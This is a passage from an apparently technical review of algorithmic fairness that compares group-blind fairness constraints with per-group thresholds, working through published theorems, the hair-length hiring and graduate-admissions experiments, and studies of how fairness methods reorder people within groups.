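The 11-point bonus worked in the pool of twenty because only men scored 74 or 71 without the specialism. In a large applicant population, some women would also have those scores and no specialism. Those women would lose their posts along with the men, while women who scored 68 and 66 with the specialism would gain posts.

This reasoning applies to any group-blind rule, however good or bad, provided that every combination of features occurs among both men and women, the number of posts is fixed, and the original rule hires the people with the highest $\eta$. If the new rule changes who is hired, it drops some people from above the old cutoff and adds some from below it. Since their features occur in both sexes, the people dropped and the people added both include women and men. Some women therefore lose posts while women with lower chances of success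 gain them, and the same is true of men.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a version in which the number of acceptances can change. They again assume that nobody's features reveal for certain which of the two groups they belong to. Under the best group-blind classifier, either everyone the unconstrained classifier accepted stays accepted, or nobody new is accepted, or some people have grounds for envy within their own group, meaning that they lose a favourable decision while a member of the same group, whom the unconstrained classifier rejected, gains one. A bank that can change how many people it lends to might therefore avoid the problem by only adding or only removing approvals, but an employer with eight posts to fill cannot.

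They also study regression, where the model predicts a number, such as a salary, and demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. If the model may use the group, it can satisfy parity while preserving everyone's ranking within their own group. A woman at the 80th percentile of women's predicted salaries gets a weighted average of the 80th-percentile predictions for women and for men. If the model may not use the group, no prediction function that satisfies parity preserves these rankings, provided that the unconstrained predictions violated parity and that no combination of features identifies the group with certainty.

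In outline, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose a fair prediction $f$ preserved the order of the original predictions within each group. Then $f$ and the original prediction would rank women identically, so a fixed conversion would recover the original prediction from $f$ for women, and likewise for men. But a woman and a man can have the same features, which give them the same $f$ and the same original prediction, so the two conversions must be the same. Because $f$ has the same distribution in both groups, the original predictions must too, which contradicts the assumption that their distributions differ.

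Their formal definition requires a person with a higher original prediction to receive a strictly higher fair prediction, so a model that predicts the same salary for everybody also fails the test, although nobody overtakes anybody. The theorem therefore rules out a fair ranking that keeps all the original distinctions, but it does not by itself give the number of people who change places.

Divol and Gaucher show that the best fair prediction depends on only two things about a person, the original prediction and the same comparison of group probabilities that appears in the bracket above. It has no simple formula, so it has to be computed numerically. They also found that, in classification, a stricter rule can accept someone whom a more lenient rule rejected. For example, a woman might have a predicted 0.55 chance of success and a predicted 0.9 chance of being female, in a population with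 equal numbers of men and women. With a base cutoff of 0.6 and $\lambda$ at 0.02, she needs 0.568 and is rejected. If the base cutoff rises to 0.7 and the designer has to raise $\lambda$ to 0.1 to keep the rates equal, she needs only 0.54 and is accepted. This does not happen in every population, but where it does, no single fair score gives the best decisions at every cutoff.

Until recently, the best group-blind predictions had been described for exact parity but not for the partial parity that designers often accept. Generali Lince and colleagues describe them for two groups and two penalties on the remaining gap. The first penalty, based on the squared Wasserstein distance, depends on how far apart the two groups' distributions of predictions are. As it gets stricter, everyone's prediction moves gradually towards the fair value. The second, based on total variation, depends on the share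 of predictions that do not match across groups, however far apart they are. As it gets stricter, a person's prediction stays the same until the penalty for leaving it unmatched outweighs the accuracy lost by matching it, and then moves all at once. Two designers who aim for the same partial parity can therefore distribute the changes across people very differently, depending on which penalty they use.

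The loss in average accuracy may be small. Generali Lince and colleagues tested their method on the communities and crimes data and on 20,649 records from American law schools, where the task was to predict first-year grades and the groups were white and non-white students. With the first penalty, the group-blind predictions had nearly the same trade-off as the group-aware ones. But this comparison is of average error, and two models with similar average errors can rank the same students differently.

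### When the test score is the proxy

Economists had found the same structure while studying bans on affirmative action in American universities. Chan and Eyster (1999), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality*, modelled an admissions office that wants both able students and a diverse class. If the office may consider race, it selects the best-qualified candidates from each group. If it may not, it generally admits some candidates by chance, and so no longer selects the best-qualified from either group. In their model a ban always reduces diversity and may also lower the average quality of the class. The paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2003 as *Does Banning Affirmative Action Lower College Student Quality?*

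Chan and Eyster considered only monotone rules, under which a higher score never reduces the chance of admission, but recognised that the best rule might not be monotone. Ray and Sethi (2009), in *A Remark on Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, prove that it never is. In their model, the university sees one test score, $\theta$, for each applicant. Black applicants are a share $\beta$ of the population and tend to score lower. The university has a fixed number of places and wants the highest average score among the students it admits, subject to a minimum share for black students that is higher than scores alone would produce.

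With multipliers $\lambda$ for the places and $\mu$ for the target, the best colour-blind rule admits an applicant when

$$\theta+\lambda+\mu\,\frac{\beta f_b(\theta)}{f(\theta)}>0$$

Here $f_b$ is the density of scores among black applicants and $f$ is the density among all applicants, so the fraction is the chance that someone with that score is black. This is the same kind of rule as before, with the score in place of $\eta$. The university doesn't use an essay, postcode or surname, and the score is both the measure of merit and the proxy for race.

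Ray and Sethi assume that this chance does not change linearly with the score over any range, which excludes only exceptional cases. The best rule then uses no lotteries and admits either everyone with a given score or no one. It cannot also be monotone, because the only monotone rule without lotteries is a single cutoff, and the cutoff that fills the available places admits too few black students.

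In their numerical example, scores are normally distributed with a variance of one half and average 0 for black applicants and 1.6 for white applicants. Black applicants are 40% of the population, there are places for 25% of applicants, and the target is a class that is 20% black.

| Policy | Who gets in | Black share of class | Mean score, all | Mean score, black students | Mean score, white students |
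|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No affirmative action | Scores above 1.76 | 1% | 2.26 | 1.99 | 2.27 |
| Separate cutoffs | Black applicants above 0.81, white applicants above 1.90 | 20% | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.37 |
| Best colour-blind rule | Scores from 0.07 to 0.30, and above 1.94 | 20% | 1.87 | 0.23 | 2.28 |
| Best monotone colour-blind rule | Scores above 2.13, and 14% of those from −0.92 to 2.13 by lottery | 20% | 1.75 | 0.15 | 2.15 |

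The best colour-blind rule admits an applicant with a score of 0.2 and rejects one with a score of 1.0. About 82% of applicants with a score of 0.2 are black, compared with 26% of those with a score of 1.0. The cutoffs imply that certainty that an applicant is black is worth roughly 2.2 points of score, so the difference between 82% and 26% is worth about 1.2 points. That outweighs the second applicant's 0.8-point lead. Below 0.07, nearly every applicant is already black, so the probability of being black rises too slowly to make up for the falling score.

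The black applicants who do best on the test fare badly under this rule. In the example's normal distributions, about a third of black applicants score between 0.30 and 1.94, and all of them lose out to black applicants with lower scores. Those scoring between 1.76 and 1.94, about half of the few black applicants who would have got in without affirmative action, lose their places under a policy intended to admit more black students, though separate cutoffs would have admitted all of them.

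In the table, meeting the target with separate cutoffs lowers the average score of the class by 0.13, and meeting it with the best colour-blind rule lowers the average by another 0.26. The gap between the average scores of white and black students is 1.21 with separate cutoffs and 2.05 with the best colour-blind rule. Ray and Sethi worry that the larger gap would entrench the stereotypes that diversity is supposed to break down. The lottery rule gives higher scorers at least as good a chance of admission as lower scorers, but it produces the lowest average score of the four policies.

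These figures illustrate the theorem but are weak evidence about real universities. The two averages are 2.3 standard deviations apart, which makes the lower band easy to see and the loss from colour-blindness large. Estimates of the actual loss have to come from applicants' records. Applicants would also respond to the rule, and someone expecting a score of 1.0 could get in by deliberately answering some questions wrongly. Ray and Sethi suggest that a university could get a similar result by recruiting high scorers from elite schools and students with lower scores from largely segregated ones. Few students could move between the two kinds of school to exploit the difference, and within each kind a higher score would still have to improve an applicant's chances.

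### What carries over to trained models

These theorems give the best rules for a designer who knows the exact probabilities of success and of group membership. Real designers have to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of past cases. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) show that, even when the attribute is available, working from a finite dataset adds error because the designer has to estimate each group's cutoff.

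Most DLPs do not optimize directly for the best group-blind rule. One example is the covariance constraint, which the 20-point bonus satisfies. A trained DLP may reorder more or fewer people than the best rule would. If the number of posts is fixed, the overlap argument still applies, because it does not assume that the rule is optimal. But the argument establishes only that some reordering occurs relative to the true probabilities. Measuring how much requires experiments, such as those on the simulated hiring data in which Lipton and colleagues made hair length the proxy.

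Errors in the estimated scores also weaken the case for per-group thresholds, which depend on those scores. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, Xian and Zhao (2024) cite a construction by Woodworth and colleagues in which the chosen model class cannot represent the true probabilities, and adjusting the model's output afterwards does worse than training with the fairness constraint. But they also cite a study by Cruz and Hardt in which adjusting the output gave better trade-offs on real data.

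Xian and Zhao's method estimates the best rule by fitting separate models for the outcome and for group membership, then computing the bonuses. It works for more than two outcomes and for overlapping groups. How close it comes to parity depends on whether the estimated chances of group membership are right on average across the relevant kinds of case. Its accuracy depends on the outcome model, and errors in that model reduce accuracy more as the permitted gap shrinks, so a classifier required to reach near-exact parity may fall furthest short of the best possible rule.

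## Experiments with known discrimination in hiring and graduate admissions

A proof that some people must change places does not show how many will, or whether they deserved their old places. Real hiring records cannot show who deserved their place, because nobody knows which past decisions were right. Lipton and colleagues therefore ran two experiments on data whose faults they knew. In one, they invented job applicants and made past hiring depend only on work experience. In the other, they took real graduate admissions decisions and changed some of the women's acceptances to rejections.

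*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* cites Lipton and colleagues' first experiment for the claim that disparate learning processes (DLPs) sometimes reach parity by giving weight to irrelevant features such as hair length. The word "sometimes" is appropriate because the experiment has only two features, both chosen by the researchers.

### Hair length as a proxy for sex

Lipton and colleagues generated 2,000 applicants, used 70% of them for training and kept the other 600 for testing. Each applicant has a sex $z$, a hair length and a number of years of work experience. The printed formulas are

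$$\text{hair}\mid z{=}1\sim 35\cdot\text{Beta}(2,2),\qquad \text{hair}\mid z{=}0\sim 35\cdot\text{Beta}(2,7)$$

$$\text{experience}\mid z\sim \text{Poisson}(25+6z)-\text{Normal}(20,\,0.2)$$

$$P(\text{hired})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.5\,\times\,\text{experience}\,-\,25.5)}}$$

Hair length ranges from 0 to 35 and averages 17.5 in one group and 7.8 in the other. Only experience affects the chance of being hired, which is 8% at 9.2 years, 50% at 10.2 years and 92% at 11.2 years.

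These formulas do not match the accompanying text, which says that women have longer hair and average 5 years of experience against men's 11. The formulas give the 11 years to the group with longer hair. Replacing $6z$ with $6(1-z)$ fixes this. Lipton and colleagues almost certainly ran the corrected version, because if the long-haired group had also been more experienced, equalising the hiring rates would have penalised long hair, and they found the opposite.

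With that correction, the simulated managers hire about 15% of the women and 54% of the men. The correction also gives about one woman in six a negative amount of experience, so the numbers should not be read as estimates for real applicants. The gap comes entirely from experience, since the managers have no preference for men. If experience is a fair standard, the recorded decisions are correct by construction, so extra credit for hair length cannot fix a bias in the labels.

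Lipton and colleagues then trained a classifier with the covariance constraint from Zafar and colleagues, using code from the latter group. On the test applicants it reached a p% figure of 105%, meaning that women were selected at a slightly higher rate than men. Several women with short hair and more than 12 years of experience lost posts they would have received under past practice, while several men with long hair but too little experience gained posts. The paper gives no counts for either group.

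A short calculation shows why this had to happen. A linear classifier with two features amounts to a score of experience plus some weight $w$ times hair length. Zero covariance requires men and women to have the same average score:

$$5+17.5\,w=11+7.8\,w\quad\Rightarrow\quad w\approx 0.62$$

Ten extra units of hair length then count as much as about six years of experience. When the designer requires zero covariance, this ratio depends only on the averages of the two features, not on the hiring records or on how relevant hair length is to the job.

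If the number of posts stays the same, about 35% of applicants get one, and the cutoff on this score is a little over 18. With separate cutoffs of about 7 years for women and 13 years for men, about 35% of each group would also get posts. Four made-up applicants show the difference.

| Applicant | Experience | Hair length | Score | Past practice | Zero covariance | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
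| Woman | 13 | 5 | 16.1 | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| Woman | 8 | 20 | 20.3 | Rejected | Hired | Hired |
| Man | 12 | 6 | 15.7 | Hired | Rejected | Rejected |
| Man | 9 | 17 | 19.5 | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |

About a fifth of women with 12 years of experience would miss the cutoff under zero covariance because their hair is too short. None of them would lose a job under separate cutoffs for men and women.

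The evidence for a hidden proxy effect is complete in this population. Hair length alone predicts sex with an AUC of about 0.85, the classifier uses it, different people are hired within each sex, and biased labels cannot explain the change. The result is also not specific to the covariance method. Among people with equal experience, those with longer hair are more likely to be women, so the best possible group-blind rule would also reward longer hair.

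The experiment does not show how often real hiring data contain a feature that strongly reveals sex, has nothing to do with the job and still goes into the model. Lipton and colleagues call it a toy example and concede that nobody would knowingly put hair length into a hiring algorithm. A real model is more likely to use a feature such as field of study or a gap in employment, which may reveal sex but also be relevant to the job.

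### Two later versions of the experiment

In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) repeated the experiment with more data, using 10,000 men and 10,000 women for training and the same number of each for testing. The constrained classifier selected 30% of the women and 27% of the men. With both features on a common scale, it gave hair length a weight of 1.4 and experience a weight of 1.2.

The rerun confirms the main finding that the classifier reaches near-parity by rewarding long hair. It also shows that the classifier hired fewer people overall, which the original account leaves out. The corrected formulas imply that past practice hired about 35% of applicants, while this classifier hired 28% or 29%. Some people therefore lost posts because there were fewer posts to fill. A stricter comparison would have kept the overall selection rate the same.

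Black and colleagues also count individuals, but they count women whom the classifier treats differently from similar men, not women who lost posts because of the constraint. Their method pairs each woman with a man so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The classifier rejected 715 women whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 women whose counterparts it rejected. Many of the 715 might have been rejected under past practice too, because on average they had 1.3 standard deviations less experience than the men they were paired with.

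Compared with other women, though, the 715 tended to have shorter hair and more experience, and the 1,215 tended to have longer hair and less. That is the pattern one would expect if hair length were deciding which women benefit. (The two counts differ by 500, which is more than a three-point gap in hiring rates implies, presumably because a neural network generates the counterparts and only approximates the real men.)

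Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, changed the scenario and compared more methods. In their version, the formulas do match the description. Women again average 5 years of experience, but the men fall into two clusters, with 20% centred on 10 years and 80% on 15. Past hiring again depends only on experience. They scored each method's performance relative to the best one, which scores 1.

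| Method | Relative utility |
|---|---|
| Grabowicz and colleagues' own method | 1.000 |
| Preference-based constraint | 0.997 |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.838 |
| Equal misclassification rates | 0.777 |
| Donini and colleagues' method | 0.634 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.570 |
| Hardt and colleagues' adjustment after training | 0.328 |
| Covariance constraint for parity | 0.179 |

The covariance constraint scores lowest. Much of the poor performance probably comes from imposing any equality condition on groups whose qualifications differ this much, rather than from the use of hair as a proxy. The second-lowest score belongs to a method that needs no proxy because it adjusts decisions using the protected attribute itself. The gap in average experience is nine years here, compared with six in the original. Grabowicz and colleagues did not include per-group thresholds set for demographic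 parity, which would have separated the effect of parity from the effect of group-blindness.

The preference-based constraint requires only that neither group would prefer the treatment the other receives. It does well because an ordinary classifier already comes close to meeting that condition on fair data, so the constraint changes almost nothing.

### Graduate admissions with planted rejections

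For their second experiment, Lipton and colleagues used records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large American university over 11 years. The features included country of origin, areas of interest and scores on the GRE, a standardised admissions test. The label recorded whether faculty reviewers had judged the applicant "above the bar". Men and women had passed at rates within one percentage point of each other, so there was hardly any gap to correct.

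Lipton and colleagues therefore introduced discrimination into the data by relabelling a random 25% of the admitted women as rejected. (The printed formula multiplies each admitted woman's label by a variable that is 1 with probability 0.25, which would reject 75% of them. The text and the figure title both give 25%, so this looks like another error.) They held back half the records for testing and trained an ordinary logistic regression and one with the covariance constraint. A third model, trained to predict sex from the other features, had an AUC of only 0.59.

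The unconstrained classifier had a p% figure of 71.4%, which is a little odd. The planted rejections lower women's recorded admission rate to about 75% of men's, and a classifier that can barely distinguish women from men should not reproduce that whole gap, let alone exceed it. The cutoff may have magnified small differences in scores, which can happen when few people score far above it. The classifier may also have chosen fewer women even without the planted bias, because of how the features are distributed. Training it on the original labels would have distinguished between these explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

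The constraint raised the ratio to 77.6%, still short of the four-fifths benchmark. It did so partly by rejecting 43 people in the test set who would otherwise have been admitted, including five women whose features were more typical of male applicants. In general, the people whose decisions changed were close to the cutoff. Those with features more typical of men tended to move down, and those with features more typical of women tended to move up. Many of the people who gained were men in the second group. The five women have grounds for envy, as Divol and Gaucher define it, because some of the newly admitted applicants were women, as the figure shows.

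### Whether the five women lost places they deserved

The planted bias was random, which makes the ideal remedy easy to work out. Every woman who deserved admission had the same 25% chance of losing it, so each woman's recorded chance of admission is three quarters of her true chance:

$$P(\text{recorded as admitted}\mid x,\text{woman})=0.75\times P(\text{truly admitted}\mid x,\text{woman})$$

The relabelling multiplies every woman's score by the same number, so it leaves the order among women unchanged. If the designer may use sex, keeping the cutoff at 0.5 for men and lowering it to 0.375 for women fully corrects the bias. Since this bias gives no reason to reorder women, any reordering by the DLP seems purely harmful.

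That is too quick, because the DLP was compared with a classifier that had already reordered women. Suppose faculty decisions do not depend on sex once the features are known, and let $\eta$ be the true chance of admission and $q$ the chance that someone with those features is a woman. A group-blind classifier trained on the altered records learns

$$\eta\,(1-0.25\,q)$$

If two women each have a true chance of 0.52, but one has features that make her 10% likely to be a woman and the other 50%, the classifier gives the first 0.507 and the second 0.455. It therefore admits the first and rejects the second. The original bias fell on all women equally, but the classifier penalizes the first woman less because her features look more like a man's.

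Undoing the bias without using applicants' sex would require lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to $0.5-0.125\,q$. That cutoff is never above 0.5, so a full repair would admit more people and reject nobody whom the biased classifier had admitted. On this reasoning, the five women lost their places even though repairing the bias did not require it.

The answer changes if the programme has a fixed number of places. Admitting the applicants whom the bias had excluded then means rejecting others, and the first rejected should be borderline applicants whose male-like features had raised their scores. Some of these would be women, and the five fit the description. Checking whether they deserved their places would require the faculty's original decision on each of them, but Lipton and colleagues compare them only with the biased classifier.

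Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study the same sort of bias mathematically. In one of their models, each positive label in the disadvantaged group has a fixed probability of turning negative. They prove that, under a wide range of biases, a constraint called equal opportunity leads the learner back to the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. Equal opportunity requires that people with positive labels have the same chance of selection in both groups. Random relabelling does not systematically change the selection rate among people with positive labels, because those in the disadvantaged group who keep their positive labels are a random sample of those who had them. Demographic parity recovers the most accurate classifier under narrower conditions.

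Blum and Stangl assume that both groups have equal true rates of success, which is nearly the case in the admissions data. Parity was therefore a sensible target here, unlike in the hair-length example, where it conflicted with labels that were already correct. But they also assume that the classifier can use group membership or infer it from rich data. An AUC of 0.59 falls far short of that, so the classifier lacked the information to reach parity cleanly.

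Their work also matters for the accuracy figures, because a constraint can make a classifier look less accurate on biased labels while making it more accurate on the true ones. Lipton and colleagues do not say which labels they used to score accuracy in the admissions test, so it is hard to tell how well the figures measure decision quality.

### How much weight five can bear

If the count of five varies from sample to sample as rare events usually do, the underlying average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12. The 43 rejections make up about 1% of the roughly 4,500 people in the test set.

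Lipton and colleagues give no retraining baseline. Both classifiers are logistic regressions, so a new random seed would not have changed them. Chance in training therefore cannot explain the difference between them, and on these records the constraint caused the 43 rejections. Nobody knows how much the list would change with another split of the applicants or another random choice of which women to relabel, though borderline applicants would be the most likely to change places. Zafar and colleagues averaged their results over five random splits, and Lipton and colleagues could have done the same. Outsiders cannot, because the admissions data are not public.

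The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The constraint pushed male-looking applicants down and female-looking ones up, as the theory predicts, and random variation is unlikely to have produced that pattern. But the finding that about one in nine of those rejected were women is not a reliable estimate for any other admissions system.

### Parity gained for accuracy lost

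Lipton and colleagues also tested per-group thresholds on the admissions data. They start from the unconstrained classifier's decisions and look for the cheapest ones to change. If $\hat p$ is a rejected woman's estimated chance of admission, accepting her lowers the expected number of correct decisions by $1-2\hat p$. That is 0.04 for a woman at 0.48 and 0.20 for a woman at 0.40. Rejecting an accepted man costs $2\hat p-1$. Each possible change then gets a score, the progress towards the target ratio divided by the accuracy lost:

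$$c=\frac{1}{n_b\,(1-2\hat p)}\ \text{ for a rejected woman},\qquad c=\frac{p/100}{n_a\,(2\hat p-1)}\ \text{ for an accepted man}$$

Here $n_b$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of women and men, and $p$ is the target. Working down the list from the highest score is the same as gradually lowering the women's cutoff and raising the men's.

At the same accuracy, the thresholds reached a p% figure of 78.3% and the DLP reached 77.6%. That difference alone is negligible, and a handful of decisions could probably reverse it. More importantly, the DLP could not exceed 77.6% on these data, whereas the thresholds reached about 100% while losing less than one further percentage point of accuracy.

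However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reordering. The two methods had equal accuracy but slightly different selection rates, and the paper does not report how many people changed places under the thresholds. No woman can have lost a place, because the procedure never rejects an accepted woman. But the women stayed in the order the biased classifier had given them, which reflected its preference for male-like features.

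Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets without adding any bias to them. The last column gives the p% that the thresholds achieved when their accuracy matched the constrained classifier's.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Prediction | Accuracy, unconstrained → constrained | p%, unconstrained → constrained | p%, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | Earns over $50,000 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 31 → 29 | 52.9 |
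| Marketing | Marital status | Subscribes | 0.89 → 0.89 | 82 → 102 | 100.3 |
| Credit | Sex | Defaults | 0.82 → 0.74 | 88 → 85 | 100.0 |
| Employee | Marital status | Leaves the company | 0.87 → 0.86 | 65 → 69 | 100.4 |
| Customer | Marital status | Leaves the company | 0.80 → 0.79 | 49 → 84 | 100.2 |

The text says the constraint worsened the ratio only on Credit, but the ratio also fell on Income, from 31% to 29%. The table's Income row also mislabels 30.6% as the protected group's share of high earners. That is the men's rate, as confirmed by the counts in Zafar and colleagues' larger version of the data, where 31% of men and 11% of women earn over $50,000.

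The constraint was meant to raise the ratio but lowered it in two cases out of five. This is stronger evidence about this constraint than about DLPs in general. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes the covariance approach as a linear relaxation because it replaces the yes-or-no decision with the score behind it. The substitution can fail because the average scores for men and women can move closer together while the decisions stay the same, as would happen in the pool of twenty if the top woman's score rose from 88 to 120. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, show that a model can satisfy many such relaxed constraints and still be "surprisingly unfair".

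Zafar and colleagues did raise the ratio on the income data, so the fall there may be specific to one split or one setting. Lipton and colleagues describe their figures as the strongest they could get from the method. That cannot be right for Income and Credit on the test data, because a constraint too loose to have any effect would have left them at 31% and 88%.

The thresholds clearly beat the constrained classifier on four datasets. On Marketing, both methods come within two points of parity. This is good evidence that the covariance method gives up more accuracy than it needs to for parity. The table reports only rates, so it doesn't show whose predictions change. The datasets are also a poor match for hiring and admissions, where the positive prediction is an outcome the applicant wants. In three of them, the "positive" prediction is that someone will default or leave. On Credit, closing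 the gap could mean predicting that more women will default.

The overall selection rate also changes. In the Customer data, the share of married people predicted to leave rose only from 15% to 16%, while the share of unmarried people fell from 30% to 19%. The ratio between the two improved mostly because the classifier made fewer positive predictions.

In their published reviews for NeurIPS 2018, none of the three reviewers of the paper by Lipton and colleagues asked about repeated runs or the count of five women. One thought the theory followed almost directly from earlier work and called the experimental results "fairly unsurprising", but saw the paper's main value in showing how far DLPs fall short. Another objected that the paper shows only that existing DLPs have drawbacks, not whether reducing disparity requires treating groups differently, which is the question in its title. The third,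 who raised the paper's score after the authors replied, asked when the results would appear in real settings, where nobody has the ideal classifier, and requested a comparison with separate models for each group.

### When blindness itself misranks candidates

Separate models for each group matter when a feature predicts outcomes differently across groups. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) gives a hypothetical example, drawing on an argument by computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. A technology company predicts job performance from applicants' records, including how many elective computer science courses they took. Minority students have taken fewer of these courses, partly because they felt alienated in them. As a result, the number of courses strongly predicts performance for majority applicants but barely predicts it for minority applicants.

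In Ho and Xiang's synthetic data, a single model fitted to everyone shows a strong link between electives and performance. Separate models for each group show a strong link for the majority and almost none for the minority. A company using the single model would turn away many minority applicants who would have done well.

The ordinary model, which has no fairness constraint, misranks applicants because it doesn't use group membership. This affects the order within the minority group as well as the gap between groups. Suppose two minority applicants would perform equally well, but one took six electives and the other took one. If the model gives 4 points per course, it scores the first applicant 20 points higher for no good reason.

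Applying per-group thresholds to this score would not help much. A lower cutoff for minority applicants would admit more of them, but selection among them would still depend on how many electives they took, and so would be close to random. The theorem supporting separate cutoffs assumes that scores are correct within each group, which these are not. It would be better, as Ho and Xiang suggest, to weight electives differently for each group, which requires knowing each applicant's group.

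A DLP could even improve matters for the minority. If electives were the only feature, the two groups' average scores could be equal only if the weight on electives were zero. Minority applicants would then no longer be helped or hurt by a feature that is uninformative about them, but the company would lose useful information about everyone else. Compared with the original model, this would count as a large within-group reordering, though for minority applicants it would be a correction. Ho and Xiang do not give the formula behind their data or count the applicants affected, so their example shows that such a case is possible but not how often it occurs. Estimating its frequency would require records of how people from both groups performed after they were hired, including some whom the model would have rejected.

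## Comparisons of fairness methods by who gains and who loses

The graduate admissions experiment, in which 43 applicants lost places, tested one constraint on one set of records. In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) compared seven fairness methods on the same people, using five public datasets. They first trained a neural network with no fairness condition, then applied each method and measured how much it changed the order of people within each group.

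Three of the methods keep the network's scores and adjust the decisions afterwards. The other four produce new scores. Learning fair representations re-encodes everyone's features to remove whatever correlates with the protected attribute. The disparate impact remover edits the features so that they reveal less about group membership, while keeping the order within each group. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second model trained to predict the protected attribute. The meta fair classifier builds a chosen fairness measure into the training.

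### Counting reversals inside each group

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same people by looking at every possible pair:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the pool of twenty, the ten women form 45 pairs, and adding 20 points for the specialism reverses four of them. The woman with 79 falls behind the women with 68, 66 and 61, and the woman with 48 falls behind the one with 42. Tau is therefore (41 − 4)/45, or 0.82. The last reversal lowers tau even though neither woman gets a post under either rule, because tau measures changes in rank, not changes in who gets a post. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that change order is $(1-\tau)/2$.

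Goethals and colleagues calculated tau separately for each group. In each cell below, the protected group comes first.

| Data and groups | Fair representations | Disparate impact remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (women / men) | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| Dutch census (women / men) | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
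| Florida defendants (African-American / other) | 0.15 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.94 |
| Law students (non-white / white) | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.91 | −0.87 / −0.74 |
| Portuguese pupils (male / female) | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.79 |

A tau of 0.99 means that the disparate impact remover reversed the order of about one pair in 200 on the Dutch data. Adversarial debiasing had a tau of 0.78 for women in the census income data, which means that it reversed the order of 11% of the pairs.

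The negative values for law students are probably due to a mistake in the setup, because the model seems to have its two classes reversed. Goethals and colleagues cite the tau of −0.76 across both groups as a sign of how random the effects can be. But the classifier got only 22% of its predictions right on who would pass the bar exam, when 89% of the students passed. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks someone who passed above someone who failed, was 0.122. Reversing its ranking would give 0.878, almost the same as the original network's 0.882.

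Learning fair representations gives a stranger result. On both census datasets its tau within each sex is about zero, so the new order among women had nothing to do with the old one, and likewise among men. Yet on the census income data the two rankings of the whole pool still had a tau of 0.32, which must come from pairs of one man and one woman. The AUC for predicting high income was 0.62 overall, but 0.50 among women and 0.51 among men. Men are about 85% of the high earners in these data and 61% of everyone else, so a score that recorded a person's sex and nothing else would have an AUC of

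$$0.5+\frac{0.85-0.61}{2}=0.62$$

A method meant to remove information about sex seems to have produced a score that contained mostly information about sex. Goethals and colleagues used default settings throughout, so a tuned version might do much better.

The three methods that adjust decisions after scoring have a tau of 1 because they leave the scores unchanged. Per-group thresholds also keep decisions in score order within each group. But equalized odds postprocessing, another of the three, switches the decisions of randomly chosen people in each group until the groups' error rates match. Someone with a low score can then be accepted while someone in the same group with a high score is rejected, and tau doesn't measure this.

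A designer who knows each candidate's group can avoid reordering candidates within a group. *hyperFA*IR* (2025) describes a ranking method that does this while guaranteeing representation in the top places, and selects the best candidates available under those conditions.

### Selection rates that distort accuracy

A score that reflects little besides a person's sex can still satisfy demographic parity if the classifier selects almost nobody. On the census income data, the share of people selected ranged from 0.5% to 39.3%, depending on the method.

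| Method | Share selected | Selection-rate gap (points) | Accuracy | AUC (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.7% | 26.0 | 80.6% | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| Fair representations | 0.5% | 0.5 | 76.6% | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 16.1% | 9.0 | 82.0% | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Reject-option classification | 39.3% | 5.5 | 72.8% | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| Per-group thresholds | 16.7% | 0.5 | 79.3% | 0.81 / 0.83 |

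Learning fair representations beats reject-option classification, which switches the network's least certain decisions, on both accuracy and the gap. But a method can be accurate here while selecting few people, because only 23.9% of the people in the data earn more than $50,000 and rejecting everybody would be right 76.1% of the time. Reject-option classification selects 39.3%, so at least 15% of its decisions must be wrong however well it ranks people. Its scores are those of the original network, so an employer with a fixed number of posts could use them to fill the posts sensibly, whereas the scores from learning fair representations would be useless for choosing among women or among men.

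Goethals and colleagues therefore recommend comparing methods by how well they rank people within each group, then setting cutoffs to fit the number of places and the fairness condition. Adversarial debiasing ranks people within groups slightly better than the original network, even though it reversed the order of about a tenth of the pairs within each sex. This is consistent with the proof that per-group thresholds are the most accurate rule, because the proof assumes correct scores and the original network was untuned.

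The methods also often failed to achieve parity. Adversarial debiasing reordered the 649 Portuguese pupils but widened the gap in rates from 10 points to 57.

### Similar results, different people

Methods that reach similar accuracy and parity might still change different people's decisions. Krco, Laugel and colleagues tested this with five parity methods on five datasets in *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023, revised 2024). They identified everyone whose decision at least one method changed, compared with an ordinary neural network, and calculated the share whose decisions every method changed. That share was below 9% on every dataset and below 2% on records of credit card customers.

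That measure exaggerates the disagreement when one method changes decisions for far fewer people than the others. In the credit data, reject-option classification changed 0.42% of decisions and exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.41%. Even if the second method had changed every decision that the first did, the overlap would be only 2.3%. The maximum possible overlap in the census income data is about 45%, so an overlap below 9% is stronger evidence of disagreement there.

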